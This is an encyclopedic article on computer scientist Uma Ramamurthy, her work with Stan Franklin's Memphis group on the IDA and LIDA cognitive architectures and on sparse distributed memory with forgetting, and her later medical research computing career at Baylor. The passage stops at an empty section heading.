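# Uma Ramamurthy: Cognitive Computing Research at the University of Memphis and Later Career

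## Education, posts and the Memphis research group

Uma Ramamurthy is a computer scientist who directs research computing at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston. She earned her doctorate at the University of Memphis under Stan Franklin, a mathematician turned cognitive scientist, and published with him from 1998 to 2012 on learning, memory, the self and consciousness in computer programs. She helped develop LIDA, a computer model of the mind, with Franklin, the psychologist Bernard Baars, Sidney D'Mello and others. LIDA's central mechanism comes from Baars's global workspace theory, which explains consciousness as a way of making one piece of information available to the whole mind at once.

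Franklin's group was early in turning a scientific theory of consciousness into running software, which is the main reason people still read its papers. After Franklin died in 2023, Graesser, Kugele and Strain collected tributes from his colleagues in *Academic World of Stan Franklin*. The philosopher David Chalmers called the global workspace software trailblazing and regarded recent language models with a global workspace design as its descendants. Antonio Chella, who founded a journal of machine consciousness, considered the Memphis systems the only solid working systems of their time based on a theory of consciousness. Memorial tributes tend to be generous, but John Jackson, a friend of Franklin's in Southampton who had also written on global workspace models, admitted in the same collection that he had repeatedly tried to master the group's designs and could never keep their structure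 in his head. He thought this was why so few people appreciated them.

### Education

Baylor College of Medicine's *Uma Ramamurthy, Ph.D., MBA* lists three degrees without years: a master's in computer and information sciences from the University of Alabama in Birmingham, a doctorate in computer science from the University of Memphis, and an MBA from Memphis's Fogelman College of Business and Economics. VIICTR's *Uma Ramamurthy*, an entry in a directory of medical researchers, mentions training in electrical engineering but gives no degree or school for it.

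The year of Ramamurthy's doctorate comes from two online databases of academic supervision. Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Stanley Phillip Franklin* and Academic Tree's *Stanley P. Franklin* both give 2004, with Franklin as supervisor. Such databases rely on users for entries and corrections, and they contain mistakes. Academic Tree places the doctorate of another Franklin student, Tamas Madl, at McMaster University, while the genealogy project and the Memphis group both list Manchester. But the two databases differ often enough that neither appears to be simply copied from the other, so their agreement is some evidence for 2004. Neither database gives the title of Ramamurthy's dissertation, nor do her institutional profiles.

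Ramamurthy recalled in her tribute that she met Franklin in 1990 in his computer science office. She remembered spending hours discussing ideas with him there or on walks around campus while she worked on her doctorate, and talking about research over lunch after she graduated, while she still lived in Memphis. Her first papers with him date from 1998. She received her degree fourteen years after they met, but no source records when she enrolled, so it is unclear how long the doctorate took.

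### The group and its members

Franklin began as a topologist, studying the properties that shapes keep when they are stretched or bent. He returned to Memphis, his home city, in 1972 to chair the mathematics department, and turned to artificial intelligence and cognitive science in the mid-1980s. With the psychologist Art Graesser and the philosopher Terry Horgan, he set up the Institute for Intelligent Systems to study intelligence in people, animals and machines. He retired at the end of 2013 but continued to supervise students and publish. Twenty-five doctoral students completed their degrees under him, according to University of Memphis' *Stan Franklin*.

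Ramamurthy did her Memphis research in the Cognitive Computing Research Group, which Franklin founded. Myles Bogner, who joined as a graduate student in the 1990s, knew it as the "Conscious" Software Research Group (the quotation marks were part of the name). The group's membership list, *Current Memphis Members*, mixes entries from many years but is the best guide to who did what. Franklin led the group's two large projects: IDA, a program for assigning sailors to jobs, and LIDA, which grew out of it. Baars, an external member, is a cognitive psychologist whose experiments dealt with language and speech production. He supplied the theory that the software implemented. D'Mello met Franklin in the summer of 2002, when he was applying for the master's programme, and worked on several parts of LIDA while studying emotion in computing and automated tutoring. He is now at the University of Colorado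 Boulder.

For several of Franklin's other students, the list names the component each built. Bogner wrote the consciousness module, Arpad Kelemen the part that matched jobs to requirements, Ravikumar Kondadadi the deliberation component, and Ashraf Anwar a memory based on Pentti Kanerva's design. Aregahegn Negatu worked on how the agent chose its actions. Ramamurthy's entry instead gives her interests as perception, conceptual learning, the self and memory systems in cognitive agents. These fit her publications, which range across the architecture, but without a named component, her individual contribution is harder to identify than Bogner's or Kelemen's.

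The Cognitive Computing Research Group's bibliography, *Papers*, lists twenty-five items co-written by Ramamurthy, including conference presentations. Franklin co-authored all of them, D'Mello eleven and Baars seven.

### Agents, codelets and the global workspace

The group used "software agent" to mean a program that senses its surroundings and acts on them over time in pursuit of its own agenda. The definition comes from Franklin and Graesser's *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?*, a 1996 workshop paper that, according to Graesser, has about 4,600 citations. Their full definition also requires that the agent's actions affect what it senses later, which excludes many programs. A payroll program, for example, is not an agent because the payments it issues do not normally change the data it receives next. Something as simple as a thermostat does qualify, so calling a program an agent does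 not imply that it is intelligent, let alone conscious.

The Memphis agents did much of their work through codelets, small pieces of code that run independently and each do one simple task. A codelet might only look for a date in an incoming message. Franklin's group took the word from Copycat, a program by Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell that solves analogy puzzles with strings of letters. This design makes it easy to add abilities one at a time. It also makes the codelets hard to coordinate, because the codelet that finds the date cannot identify which others could use it.

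Baars had proposed a solution to the same problem in people. In *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988), he described the mind as a large collection of specialised processes, nearly all of them unconscious and working at the same time. Each is fast and competent within its own narrow field, but it cannot handle a situation outside that field alone and usually cannot identify which other process would help. In Baars's theory, the processes share a global workspace with very limited capacity. They form coalitions that compete to place information there. The workspace broadcasts the winning content to all the other processes, and any that can use it respond. According to the theory, content becomes conscious when it wins this competition and is broadcast.

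The theory explains why people can attend to only one or two things at once, although their brains do an enormous amount simultaneously. The benefit of this bottleneck is that any part of the system can help respond to an unexpected event, without anyone having worked out beforehand which part would be needed.

Turning this into software required specifying exactly what a coalition is, how one wins, and how the broadcast reaches everything else. According to the membership list, Bogner was the first to settle these matters for codelets. He did so for CMattie, an agent that grew out of an earlier clerical program for handling seminar announcements, and his module later became part of IDA. Jackson, however, wrote that another team member, Jeff Whitledge, had made the first computer implementation of global workspace theory, using Jackson's 1987 paper as the specification. The accounts may both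 be right, since Whitledge could have built a simpler version without codelets, but neither gives enough detail to tell. Ramamurthy came to this work early, and Bogner co-wrote two of her first papers, which were about how an agent might learn new concepts.

### From sailors to a model of the mind

IDA stands for Intelligent Distribution Agent, and "distribution" is the Navy's word for sending people where it needs them. Sailors change posts at the end of each tour of duty. Navy staff called detailers find the next job and negotiate it with the sailor, weighing the sailor's wishes against the Navy's rules and vacancies. IDA was meant to do the detailers' work. The group's first paper on it appeared in 1998, and Graesser recalled a large Navy grant from around 2000.

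The job suited Franklin's purposes because it required most of the abilities one would want in a mind, but its environment consisted only of e-mail and databases. Suppose a sailor writes to ask for a shore posting near a particular city. Some codelets pick out the name and the request from the message, and others fetch the sailor's record. The job-matching module produces a few candidates. Then a codelet that only checks dates finds that the best of these jobs begins before the sailor can get there. If that finding wins the competition, it is broadcast to every other part of IDA at once, so programmers didn't have to connect the date-checking codelet to each part separately. The deliberating part can then try a later start, the matching part can look for another vacancy, and the part that writes messages can prepare to raise the problem with the sailor.

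How well IDA did its job is harder to establish. Jackson wrote that it discussed new assignments with sailors by e-mail and convinced them that they were dealing with a human. He was an admirer from outside the group, writing from memory some two decades later, and he gave no figures. The group came to value IDA most as a model of the human mind, and even if Jackson was right, a program can converse convincingly on one narrow subject without modeling the mind well.

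IDA had an obvious gap as a model, since its designers had to put in by hand nearly everything it could do. LIDA, the "Learning IDA", added ways for an agent to acquire new categories, remember events and pick up skills. The project also became more general. IDA was a program built to assign sailors to jobs for one employer, while LIDA is a design for many possible agents and a set of proposals about how human and animal minds work. Papers from 2014 and 2015 still spell out the name as Learning Intelligent *Distribution* Agent, but by 2022 "Distribution" had become *Decision*, which suits the broader model.

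The first three papers in the group's bibliography with LIDA in their titles date from 2006, and Ramamurthy is the first author of two. Titles are a rough guide, and Franklin had main responsibility for the project throughout, but these indicate that she was among the people who introduced the new model to other researchers. Both of her first-author papers focus on the cognitive cycle, the model's repeated sequence from perception through broadcast to action.

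### What the group meant by "conscious"

Franklin and his students defined a "conscious" software agent as one that implements global workspace theory. They kept the quotation marks and did not claim that such agents were sentient. IDA meets this definition because of how its parts exchange information, which a programmer can check by reading the code.

The definition depends on the difference between functional and phenomenal consciousness. Functional consciousness is the role that consciousness plays in a system, such as selecting the most important information and broadcasting it to the rest of the system. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, or what it is like to be the system. People normally have both together. Someone who notices the smell of burning can at once talk about it, remember it and act on it, which is functional, and also experiences the particular quality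 of the smell, which is phenomenal. Chalmers, who gave his first departmental talk at Memphis in 1991 at Franklin's invitation, is the philosopher most closely associated with the view that a complete account of the functions would still leave the experience unexplained.

This distinction limits what we can conclude from the Memphis software. A working agent is good evidence that selection and broadcast can coordinate many independent processes, which was an open question in the 1990s that philosophical argument alone could not have answered. It is much weaker evidence about experience. Even if experience consists in having the right functions, IDA may not have enough of them, and if experience is something beyond those functions, successful broadcasting cannot establish whether IDA has it.

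Chalmers recalled that everyone asked whether LIDA was conscious and that Franklin, like almost everyone else, said no. Franklin, Baars and Ramamurthy still pursued the subject in a short 2008 piece, *A Phenomenally Conscious Robot?*, and in 2009 Ramamurthy and Franklin wrote about designs that might support both kinds of consciousness in a machine.

### Houston and medical research computing

After her doctorate, Ramamurthy was a postdoctoral fellow at the Institute for Intelligent Systems. The only source for the fellowship is the group's membership list, which gives no dates for it. According to the same entry, she was next a faculty member at Baylor College of Medicine and Texas Children's Hospital, the Houston hospital where Baylor's pediatrics department works.

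Her profiles agree that she is Executive Director of Research IT in Baylor's Office of Research, but they differ on her academic rank. None is dated, so the newest paper listed, where there is one, gives a rough date. VIICTR's profile (newest paper August 2026) and Baylor College of Medicine's own (June 2024) both list her as an associate professor in the pediatrics department. The profile from Gulf Coast Consortia, an alliance of research institutions in the Houston area, lists her as an assistant professor and includes no papers. Most likely she was promoted and the consortia's profile does not reflect it, though no source gives a date for a promotion. The University of Houston's profile (January 2025) lists a separate appointment as adjunct assistant professor of computer science. Adjunct posts are usually part-time, and this one does not conflict with a higher rank at Baylor.

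Research computing in a medical school means the systems that doctors and scientists use to collect, secure and share data. Ramamurthy's stated interests are paperless clinical trials, the architecture of health IT systems, and new IT for medical research. According to the Gulf Coast profile, she has managed technology for more than 21 years and belongs to the consortia's group on artificial intelligence in healthcare.

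An early example is a 2009 paper by Onar, Ramamurthy, Wallace and Boyett on the Pediatric Brain Tumor Consortium, a network of hospitals that tests new treatments for children with brain tumours. It covers the consortium's experience with phase I trials, the first stage of testing, in which researchers look for a safe dose. Childhood brain tumours are rare, and a single hospital sees too few patients to run such a trial quickly, so the hospitals have to pool their cases. They must share records and brain scans without losing them or exposing anyone's identity, and the paper describes a secure, distributed system for doing this. Two earlier papers co-written by Ramamurthy deal with the consortium's imaging centre (2007) and with quality control for its magnetic resonance scans (2008), which is needed because differences between scanners can make a tumour seem to have shrunk when it has not.

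The later work is more varied. In 2024 Blackburn and nine co-authors, including Ramamurthy, published a paper on a smartphone application that surgical team members use to report complications in hospital patients as they happen. The usual alternative is to reconstruct complications afterwards from the patient's notes, which works only if someone recorded them. In August 2026 Martinus and colleagues, including Ramamurthy, published a study that aimed to use CT scans to sort people with cirrhosis, or severe scarring of the liver, by their risk of liver cancer. They used radiomics, in which software turns a scan into a large set of numbers for features such as texture and shape, some of them too subtle for a radiologist to see. Other papers concern lung transplant registries, newborn screening for sickle cell anemia in Angola, and the measurement of fetal growth.

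Author lists in medicine are long and give little information about who did what. The most cited of these papers, a 2016 study of gene sequencing in children with solid tumours, lists Ramamurthy twenty-second of thirty-three named authors. Her post and stated interests suggest that she contributed data systems more often than clinical findings, but the citations cannot confirm that for any particular paper. VIICTR compiles its list automatically from MEDLINE and other databases and warns that it may contain errors.

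Ramamurthy continued her Memphis research after the medical work began. From 2007 to 2012 she published nine papers with Franklin's group and three with the brain tumour consortium. The paper on the consortium's data system and two of her articles on machine consciousness came out in 2009.

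## Concept learning, episodic memory and forgetting in software agents

Ramamurthy's first four papers with Franklin, published between 1998 and 2001, deal with how a software agent can learn. The agent in the early ones was CMattie, the seminar program, which corresponded with organisers by e-mail and sent out a weekly announcement. Such an agent needs concepts such as speaker, room and seminar series. If its designers supply all of them in advance, it will be unable to handle an organiser's announcement of a kind of event they left out, like a doctoral defence.

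*Conscious Learning in an Adaptive Software Agent* (Ramamurthy, Bogner and Franklin, 1998) and a book chapter by the same three in 2000 treat this learning together with the agent's "consciousness". Negatu co-wrote the other two papers. The catalogue entries for the papers have no abstracts and don't show how CMattie was supposed to acquire a concept or whether it ever did so in a test. In *An Architecture for Emotion*, also from 1998, McCauley and Franklin wrote of what CMattie "will be able to" do, so at least part of the agent was probably still a plan. They wanted its learning to depend on emotional reactions to changes in its surroundings.

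The memory research that Ramamurthy, D'Mello and Franklin first presented in 2003 is much better documented and includes simulations with numerical results. It addresses cases where an agent has to recall one particular event rather than a concept that covers many.

### A memory for recent events

Ramamurthy, D'Mello and Franklin (2006), in *Realizing Forgetting in a Modified Sparse Distributed Memory System*, used the example of a parked car. Someone who drives to work has parked in the same garage hundreds of times. Because similar events interfere with one another, they merge in long-term memory into a general memory of parking there, which doesn't help the driver find the car that evening. Yet people can usually remember where they parked that day and what they had for lunch, though they forget these details a day or so later.

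The three authors therefore hypothesised that people have a transient episodic memory, a separate store that keeps the details of recent events for a few hours or about a day. The psychologist Martin Conway had proposed something similar on different evidence, and Alan Baddeley had added a short-lived store for episodes to his account of working memory. Franklin, Baars, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2005), in *The Role of Consciousness in Memory*, went further and proposed that conscious contents can reach long-term memory only through the transient store. They admitted that their model agreed with experiments only qualitatively, and they hoped experimenters would test the hypotheses.

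If they are right, whatever the transient store loses before the transfer never becomes a lasting memory, so how it forgets determines what the agent will remember for years.

### How sparse distributed memory works

The group used Pentti Kanerva's sparse distributed memory as the store. It holds patterns of ones and zeros. If each pattern has 1,000 bits, there are 2^1000 possible patterns, too many for any computer to reserve space for each. The programmer therefore picks a random sample of about a million and creates storage only at those addresses. Each of these hard locations has a fixed 1,000-bit address and 1,000 counters, one for each bit.

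To store a pattern, the program measures the Hamming distance between the pattern and every hard location's address, which is the number of positions where the two strings of bits differ. The locations within a set radius form the access sphere, which typically contains about a thousand locations in a memory of a million. At each of these locations, the program adds 1 to the counter for each position where the pattern has a 1 and subtracts 1 where it has a 0. Storing the same pattern again pushes the counters further in the same direction, which is how the design represents rehearsal.

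For example, after the program writes the four-bit pattern 1011 to a location, the counters there stand at +1, −1, +1 and +1. After it also writes 1001 there, they stand at +2, −2, 0 and +2. The patterns cancel out in the third position, so the program can no longer recover that bit from this location alone. Other locations, close to 1011 but too far from 1001 to store it, still hold the bit. Storing each pattern in many locations therefore protects it, as long as the patterns are not too alike.

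To read from memory, the program finds the hard locations in the cue's access sphere, reads a 1 from each positive counter and a 0 from the rest, and sets each bit by majority. The result is a reconstruction and may not match anything the agent ever stored. If the cue was noisy, the program uses the result as a new cue and reads again, which is called iterated reading. According to *Integer Sparse Distributed Memory* (Snaider and Franklin, 2012), a cue that starts close enough to a stored pattern leads to that pattern, typically in fewer than ten rounds. If the cue starts too far away, the readings diverge, and an agent can take this as a sign that it has no such memory. Franklin's group liked the resemblance to people, who often know straight away whether they know something.

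### Episodes with gaps

Kanerva's design is built for complete patterns, but an agent rarely has them. During an event, the agent may know who is involved and where, but not yet what they want. Its cue for recalling the event later will also have gaps. The original memory treats these gaps as random noise.

Ramamurthy, D'Mello and Franklin (2004), in *Modified sparse distributed memory as transient episodic memory for cognitive software agents*, added a third symbol, "don't care", for the missing parts of episodes and cues. The addresses of the hard locations stayed binary. A "don't care", written as a star, adds 0.5 to the distance whether it is compared with a 0 or a 1. For example, the cue `10*1*001` and a hard location at `11011011` differ in the second and seventh positions, which adds 2, and the stars in the third and fifth positions add 1, so the distance is 3.

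A random guess also adds half a unit to the distance on average, because a guessed bit is wrong half the time. So the star doesn't bring an incomplete cue any nearer to the right locations on average, but a cue with stars always selects the same locations, whereas random guesses could send the same incomplete cue to different parts of the memory on different occasions.

Others in the group were working on the same problem. The Cognitive Computing Research Group's bibliography lists a paper by Anwar and Franklin, presented in August 2004, on a version of Kanerva's memory designed to handle small cues.

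### The 2005 comparison

A year later, D'Mello, Ramamurthy and Franklin (2005) described their first tests as "perfunctory" and ran a larger comparison in *Encoding and Retrieval Efficiency of Episodic Data*. They set up 100 randomly initialised memories with 10,000 hard locations each and averaged the results. The episodes were eight-word sentences, such as "Michael answers cousin Nathan nervous queries eatery Tuesday", with fixed slots for the person acting, the verb, the recipient, the object, the place, the time and two descriptions. Each episode took 448 bits, enough for eight words of seven letters, and the researchers treated about 100 episodes as a full load. They left up to five of the eight words out of the stored episodes, and up to three more out of the cues.

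This kind of memory is poorly suited to text. The computer stores each letter as eight bits, and one wrong bit gives a different character. If the second bit of every letter in "dog" flips, only an eighth of the bits are wrong, but the word comes back as a dollar sign, a slash and an apostrophe.

At full load the episodes occupied 33.05% of the hard locations in the modified memory and 25.01% in the original. A higher figure is better, because episodes that crowd into the same locations interfere with one another. Both figures are low, though. If 96 unrelated patterns were each stored in a random 1% of the locations, together they would occupy about 62%. Sentences are far from random, because every letter's code begins with the same two bits and the same names and words recur. Hely, Willshaw and Hayes (1997), in *A new approach to Kanerva's sparse distributed memory*, had already criticised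 the original design's poor efficiency with nonrandom data. The "don't care" symbol reduced the crowding but fell far short of eliminating it.

A more direct remedy is to put the hard locations where the data will fall. D'Mello and colleagues recommended trying this, and the group had some relevant experience, since Anwar, Dasgupta and Franklin had written a 1999 paper on using genetic algorithms to initialise the memory. Outside the group, Meng, Appiah, Hunter and colleagues later built the addresses from training samples and reported significantly better recall in *A modified sparse distributed memory model for extracting clean patterns* (2009).

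The recall results favoured the modified memory more clearly. When the stored episodes had two or more words missing, the original memory settled on an answer almost every time, but hardly ever on the right one. The modified memory settled less often and was right more often. This is better for an agent, because it can try another cue when it gets no answer, while a false memory may lead it to act wrongly. Even so, the scale on the paper's graph of perfect recalls ends at 0.35, so the modified memory apparently got an episode entirely right in no more than about a third of the cases where it settled.

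D'Mello and colleagues also used a more lenient score. An episode earned 1 point if every word could be recovered, 0.75 if one could not, 0.5 if two could not, and 0 otherwise. The original memory scored zero at the two highest loads, about 75 and 100 episodes. The modified memory did best when about three words were missing from the stored episodes. Its designers thought the stars drew nearby cues towards those episodes. That may be right, but episodes with gaps also have fewer words to get wrong, which could explain part of the gain.

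Another weakness of the lenient score is that it counted a word as recoverable with up to two wrong letters, on the grounds that software like a spelling checker could repair it. In the 2006 paper, the same three authors refused to use such software because it did not seem "cognitively plausible", so the 2005 scores are generous by their later standard.

### Making the memory forget

Psychologists have attributed forgetting to interference between similar memories, to traces fading with time, and to failure to retrieve traces that survive. Sparse distributed memory produces interference and failed retrievals without any extra programming. When used for sentences, it produced too much interference, so Ramamurthy and colleagues added decay to remove weak traces before they could corrupt others. The proceedings list Ramamurthy as first author, although the group's bibliography puts D'Mello first.

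In each decay cycle, the program reduces every counter, by a lot if it is nearly empty and by very little if it is full. An episode that the agent has stored many times therefore outlasts one stored once or twice.

The authors tried two curves for this. The first is exponential and falls steeply towards zero, as e^(−ax) does, where x is the counter's content as a share of its maximum. With a = 5, that expression gives a decay rate of about 0.37 for a counter one-fifth full, 0.08 for one half full, and less than 0.01 for a full one. The second is an upside-down sigmoid, or S-curve:

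f(x) = 1 − 1/(1 + e^(−a(x − c)))

Here c marks the middle of the drop and a sets its steepness. With a = 2 and c = 3, the rate is about 0.98 at x = 1, exactly 0.5 at x = 3, and about 0.02 at x = 5. The sigmoid stays high for longer before it falls, so a wider range of weak and middling counters decay quickly. The authors report that in the tests, high decay extended to locations about 80% full.

One demonstration used the exponential curve and six related episodes about two people, Richard and Vanessa. The program stored the sixth episode far more often than the others. After four decay cycles, only the last four of the six cues produced an answer. After eight cycles, only the sixth episode was left.

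The printed record of the fourth cycle gives an example of iterated reading. The fifth cue was about someone shopping for a modern necktie. The first reading contained nonsense words such as "Vafhcra". The second and third were cleaner, and the fourth was a proper sentence. The program stopped after the fifth reading because it was the same as the fourth.

But that sentence described the sixth episode, in which Vanessa selects an unusual necktie, and the cue was for the fifth. The third cue likewise brought back the fourth episode. Ramamurthy and colleagues counted all four as retrieved, "with considerable difficulty" in these two cases, though elsewhere in the paper they acknowledged that cues for weak episodes could bring back stronger, related ones. On a strict count, the memory recalled two episodes out of six. Transient episodic memory is supposed to prevent this kind of mistake, as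 when a driver tries to remember today's parking space and recalls the usual one.

The main comparison used three sets of six episodes. The program stored one episode in each set many times (120, 100 and 95) and the rest less often. The authors then counted how many of the eighteen the memory could retrieve from cues with one word missing, first without decay and then after each of 15 decay cycles. As a control, they ran a third version that subtracted a constant 0.5 from the counters each cycle. Sigmoid decay removed the weakly stored episodes within a cycle or two and kept the well-rehearsed ones for much longer, so the authors preferred it. They did not explain whether they counted it as a success when the memory returned a different episode from the one cued, which could matter a lot because each set contains five episodes that closely resemble its strongest one.

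The results show that the mechanism can separate strongly stored episodes from weak ones, but not that it keeps the right ones. The authors conclude that this filtering retains only episodes that are relevant, important, unique, urgent or emotionally charged, but the simulation varied only how many times the program stored each episode. They assumed that unusual events get more rehearsal. Parking the car, the paper's opening example, is not an unusual event, and few people rehearse it. The sigmoid would keep the parking space until evening if a decay cycle stands for half a day, but would lose it by mid-morning if a cycle stands for ten minutes. The paper doesn't tie a cycle to any length of time, so the simulation can't show whether the memory would last until the driver returns.

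The authors also did not fit their curves to human forgetting. They noted that psychologists disagree sharply about whether memories decay at all, and they did not take a side. They proposed decay as a fix for a computational problem, which fairly describes what they tested. Their main comparison used eighteen invented sentences.

### Later versions of the memory

The group kept revising Kanerva's design after these papers. In 2011, Javier Snaider and Franklin published an extended version that stored sequences better, and a year later they published one based on whole numbers.

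The second change addressed the fact that distances between binary codes can be misleading, which the "dog" example also illustrates. In ordinary binary, seven is 0111 and eight is 1000, so two neighbouring numbers differ in all four positions. Snaider and Franklin let each position in a pattern take one of, say, sixteen values, arranged in a circle so that the highest was next to the lowest, and measured distance by how far apart the values were. Each hard location therefore needed a counter for every possible value in every position. Writing a pattern added 1 to the counter for its value in each position, and reading chose the value with the highest total across the access sphere. Snaider and Franklin kept the hard locations, the access sphere, the vote and the iterated reading.

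Snaider and Franklin tested the new design with 100,000 hard locations and 5,000 random patterns. With 5% or 10% of a cue's values altered, the memory recovered every pattern they tried. At 20% it made one error in a hundred, and at 30% it recovered 65%. These results are much better than those of 2005, but the tests are hardly comparable. Kanerva's original design already handled random patterns well, and the cues contained wrong values rather than missing ones. The new design, as they described it, had no "don't care" symbol.

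In another test, Snaider and Franklin stored twelve small grey-scale images, gave the memory a new image as a cue, and got back a blend that matched none of the twelve. They presented the result as a strength because the memory had formed a general pattern from particular cases. Such blending may well help with learning a concept, but it is a fault in a memory of where the car is today, and the group had earlier used decay to address it. Snaider and Franklin considered the 2006 forgetting mechanism compatible with their design but did not report testing the two together.

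## The LIDA model and its account of learning and memory

The memory that Ramamurthy and D'Mello worked on was one component of LIDA, a model of a whole agent, from what it senses to what it does next. In *LIDA*, Ramamurthy, Baars and colleagues (2006) called it a working model of cognition. They contrasted it with models that psychologists design around one kind of experiment, and argued that a model of the mind should also be broad enough to deal with real problems.

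The fullest account of LIDA's learning, *A Cognitive Science Based Machine Learning Architecture* by D'Mello, Franklin and colleagues, appeared the same year. They objected that machine learning systems often needed large, accurate training sets, learned one task at a time and carried little over to the next. They proposed modeling machine learning on human learning, because people learn continually and often from a few examples.

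### The parts of the model

LIDA kept IDA's codelets and global workspace, and the team adapted most of the other parts from existing AI programs. Perceptual associative memory, which the agent uses to recognise things, is a network of linked nodes for objects, categories and relations, modelled on one in Copycat. When a sensor picks up a feature, activation spreads to the nodes linked with it, so stripes and hooves together might activate "zebra". What the agent recognises goes into a short-lived store called the workspace, which is separate from the global workspace and whose contents are not yet conscious. Events go first into transient episodic memory. Declarative memory keeps facts and past events for the long term.

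Procedural memory contains schemes, which are templates for action. Each has a context, an action and an expected result. Copies of the relevant schemes enter a behaviour net, which selects the one with the highest activation if the agent can carry it out and its activation is above a threshold.

### One event through the cognitive cycle

The group thought that people go through five to ten cognitive cycles a second. The table shows the nine steps of one cycle in someone who is making tea and picks up an empty milk carton. The steps come from the 2006 and 2007 papers, but the tea example was added for illustration.

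| Step | Module at work | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | Perceptual associative memory | The carton's look and low weight activate the nodes for "milk carton" and "empty". |
| 2. Percept to buffer | Workspace | Codelets copy these nodes to the workspace, which still holds the kettle and the cup. |
| 3. Local associations | Transient episodic and declarative memory | The workspace contents act as a cue. They bring back this morning's cereal and the fact that the corner shop sells milk. |
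| 4. Competition | Attention codelets | One codelet forms a coalition around the empty carton, and another around a song on the radio. |
| 5. Conscious broadcast | Global workspace | The carton is unexpected and matters for the tea, so it wins. "No milk" goes out to every module. |
| 6. Recruitment | Procedural memory | Schemes with a fitting context respond: look in the fridge, go to the shop, drink the tea black. |
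| 7. Setting up goals | Behaviour net | Copies of these schemes enter the net with the details filled in, such as which shop. The desire for tea adds to their activation. |
| 8. Choosing an action | Behaviour net | "Look in the fridge" has the highest activation. |
| 9. Taking the action | Behaviour codelets | The person opens the fridge. An expectation codelet checks for milk and, if there is none, tries to make that conscious in a later cycle. |

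Cycles can overlap, but the broadcasts come one at a time. Only the content of the broadcast is conscious, so the person is aware that there is no milk but does not consciously choose to open the fridge. A deliberate choice takes many cycles. To model it, the group borrowed William James's theory that people act on an idea unless an opposing idea comes to mind. One attention codelet proposes drinking the tea black, and another may object that it will be bitter. If no objection or rival proposal becomes conscious before the time set by a timekeeper codelet runs out, the agent acts on the proposal.

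The estimated length of a cycle grew from 100–200 milliseconds in 2005 to 200–300 in 2014 and 200–500 in 2016. The estimated number of cycles per second hardly changed, because longer cycles can overlap more.

### Three forms of learning

A LIDA agent learns from whatever it broadcasts, and each broadcast can update several memories at once.

Perceptual learning is learning to recognise things. When a familiar object appears in a broadcast, its node gains base-level activation, a lasting measure of how useful the node has been. Learning new objects requires special attention codelets. Suppose a robot sees a hedgehog for the first time. A codelet detects spines, a snout and small feet that stay together and move together but belong to no known object. If this group of features becomes conscious, the program creates a node for the animal and links it to them. When the robot sees a second hedgehog,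 a different codelet can detect the resemblance, and the program then creates a category that includes both. The robot can find only the kinds of resemblance its codelets detect, so its designers determine much of what it can learn.

Episodic learning records what happened, where and when. The program traces each node in the broadcast back to the basic feature detectors beneath it and stores that pattern in transient episodic memory, along with the agent's feelings and actions. To recall the event, the program sends the pattern through perceptual memory again. The agent therefore interprets an old event using its current categories, which may differ from those it had at the time. Memories that have not decayed pass into declarative memory periodically, while the agent is offline.

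Procedural learning creates new schemes. The agent starts with actions that have no context or result. Suppose a robot holding a rattle shakes its arm. An expectation codelet looks for changes afterwards and tries to make them conscious. If it succeeds, the program builds a scheme from what was conscious just before the action (a rattle in the hand) and just after it (a noise). Each later success reinforces the scheme, until its activation levels off.

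This method will pick up many coincidences. If a dog barks when the robot shakes an empty hand, the robot may learn that shaking its hand makes dogs bark. The group accepted this and relied on decay to remove whatever later experience did not reinforce. At five to ten broadcasts a second, an agent awake for 16 hours would have roughly 290,000 to 580,000 chances to learn, so without decay its memories would soon become unmanageable.

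### Whether awareness is enough for learning

All three forms of learning rest on the premise that conscious awareness is sufficient for learning. The group's main evidence is a 1973 experiment by the psychologist Lionel Standing. As the group describes it, people looked at 10,000 pictures for five seconds each and later recognised them with 96% accuracy, without needing to intend to learn them. The group contrasted this with the small effects that researchers find for subliminal learning, where people are unaware of what they see.

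Standing's result shows that people can recognise a huge number of pictures after seeing each one once for five seconds, but it can't show that awareness made the difference. Everyone saw the pictures consciously, so there was no comparison with people who took them in without awareness. Five seconds is also long enough for 25 to 50 of LIDA's cycles, in which someone can look around a picture, name what is in it and connect it with other things. Subliminal images typically last a small fraction of a second, so the contrast with subliminal learning mixes the effect of awareness with the effect of time. Recognising a picture is also easier than recalling it unprompted, and has little to do with learning a skill.

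The 4% of errors are also a small problem, since people had consciously seen those pictures. The errors are consistent with LIDA if the memories formed and then decayed. But the same explanation would cover any failure to remember, which makes the premise hard to test.

Amnesia is a bigger problem. In *The Role of Consciousness in Memory* (2005), Franklin, Baars, Ramamurthy and Matthew Ventura discussed the patient known as H.M. Tests showed that seeing a pattern helped him recognise it later, but he didn't remember having seen it. He was conscious when he saw it, so awareness was not sufficient for him to remember the event. In *A LIDA Cognitive Model Tutorial* (2016), Franklin, Madl and colleagues limited the claim to "unimpaired humans", which excludes H.M. They also strengthened it, proposing that consciousness is both necessary and sufficient for significant learning. They excluded subliminal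 effects as too brief and narrow to be significant.

That stronger claim has to account for implicit learning. In experiments on implicit learning, people study items that follow a hidden grammar and pick up regularities they are generally unaware of. The group points out that people are conscious of the items. But an agent that learned only the contents of its broadcasts would not learn the grammar. The 2005 paper therefore allows for unconscious inferences from conscious examples, and much of its explanation depends on them.

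### What feelings do

LIDA also assumes that feelings change the rate of learning. The 2016 tutorial cites Franklin and Ramamurthy's 2006 workshop paper, *Motivations, Values and Emotions: 3 sides of the same coin*, for the view that feelings both motivate actions and regulate learning.

*LIDA* (Franklin, Madl and colleagues, 2014) describes a feeling such as thirst as a node in perceptual memory. Each feeling is either always positive or always negative, and the node's activation is the feeling's strength. An emotion is a feeling about something, such as fear of an approaching truck. Feelings add activation to the coalitions they belong to, which helps those coalitions become conscious. If thirst is part of the broadcast, it also adds activation to schemes that have thirst in their context, so the agent is more likely to drink. The paper calls this kind of general preference for an action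 in a situation a value.

In this design, feelings replace built-in drives, which its designers considered less flexible. Many foods can satisfy hunger, and fear of one thing can carry over to something similar, whereas a programmer writing rules would have to foresee each case.

Arousal strengthens learning up to a point and then starts to interfere with it. To support this, the group cited Robert Yerkes and John Dodson's 1908 work on how the strength of a stimulus affects the speed of habit formation. Habits are closest to procedural learning, so this work only indirectly supports applying the same curve to recognition and memory for events. The 2007 paper does not specify where the curve peaks, so it is compatible with a wide range of results. The group also could not check the idea in software, since the 2016 tutorial still listed emotions as not implemented.

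### Separate memories and unwanted ones

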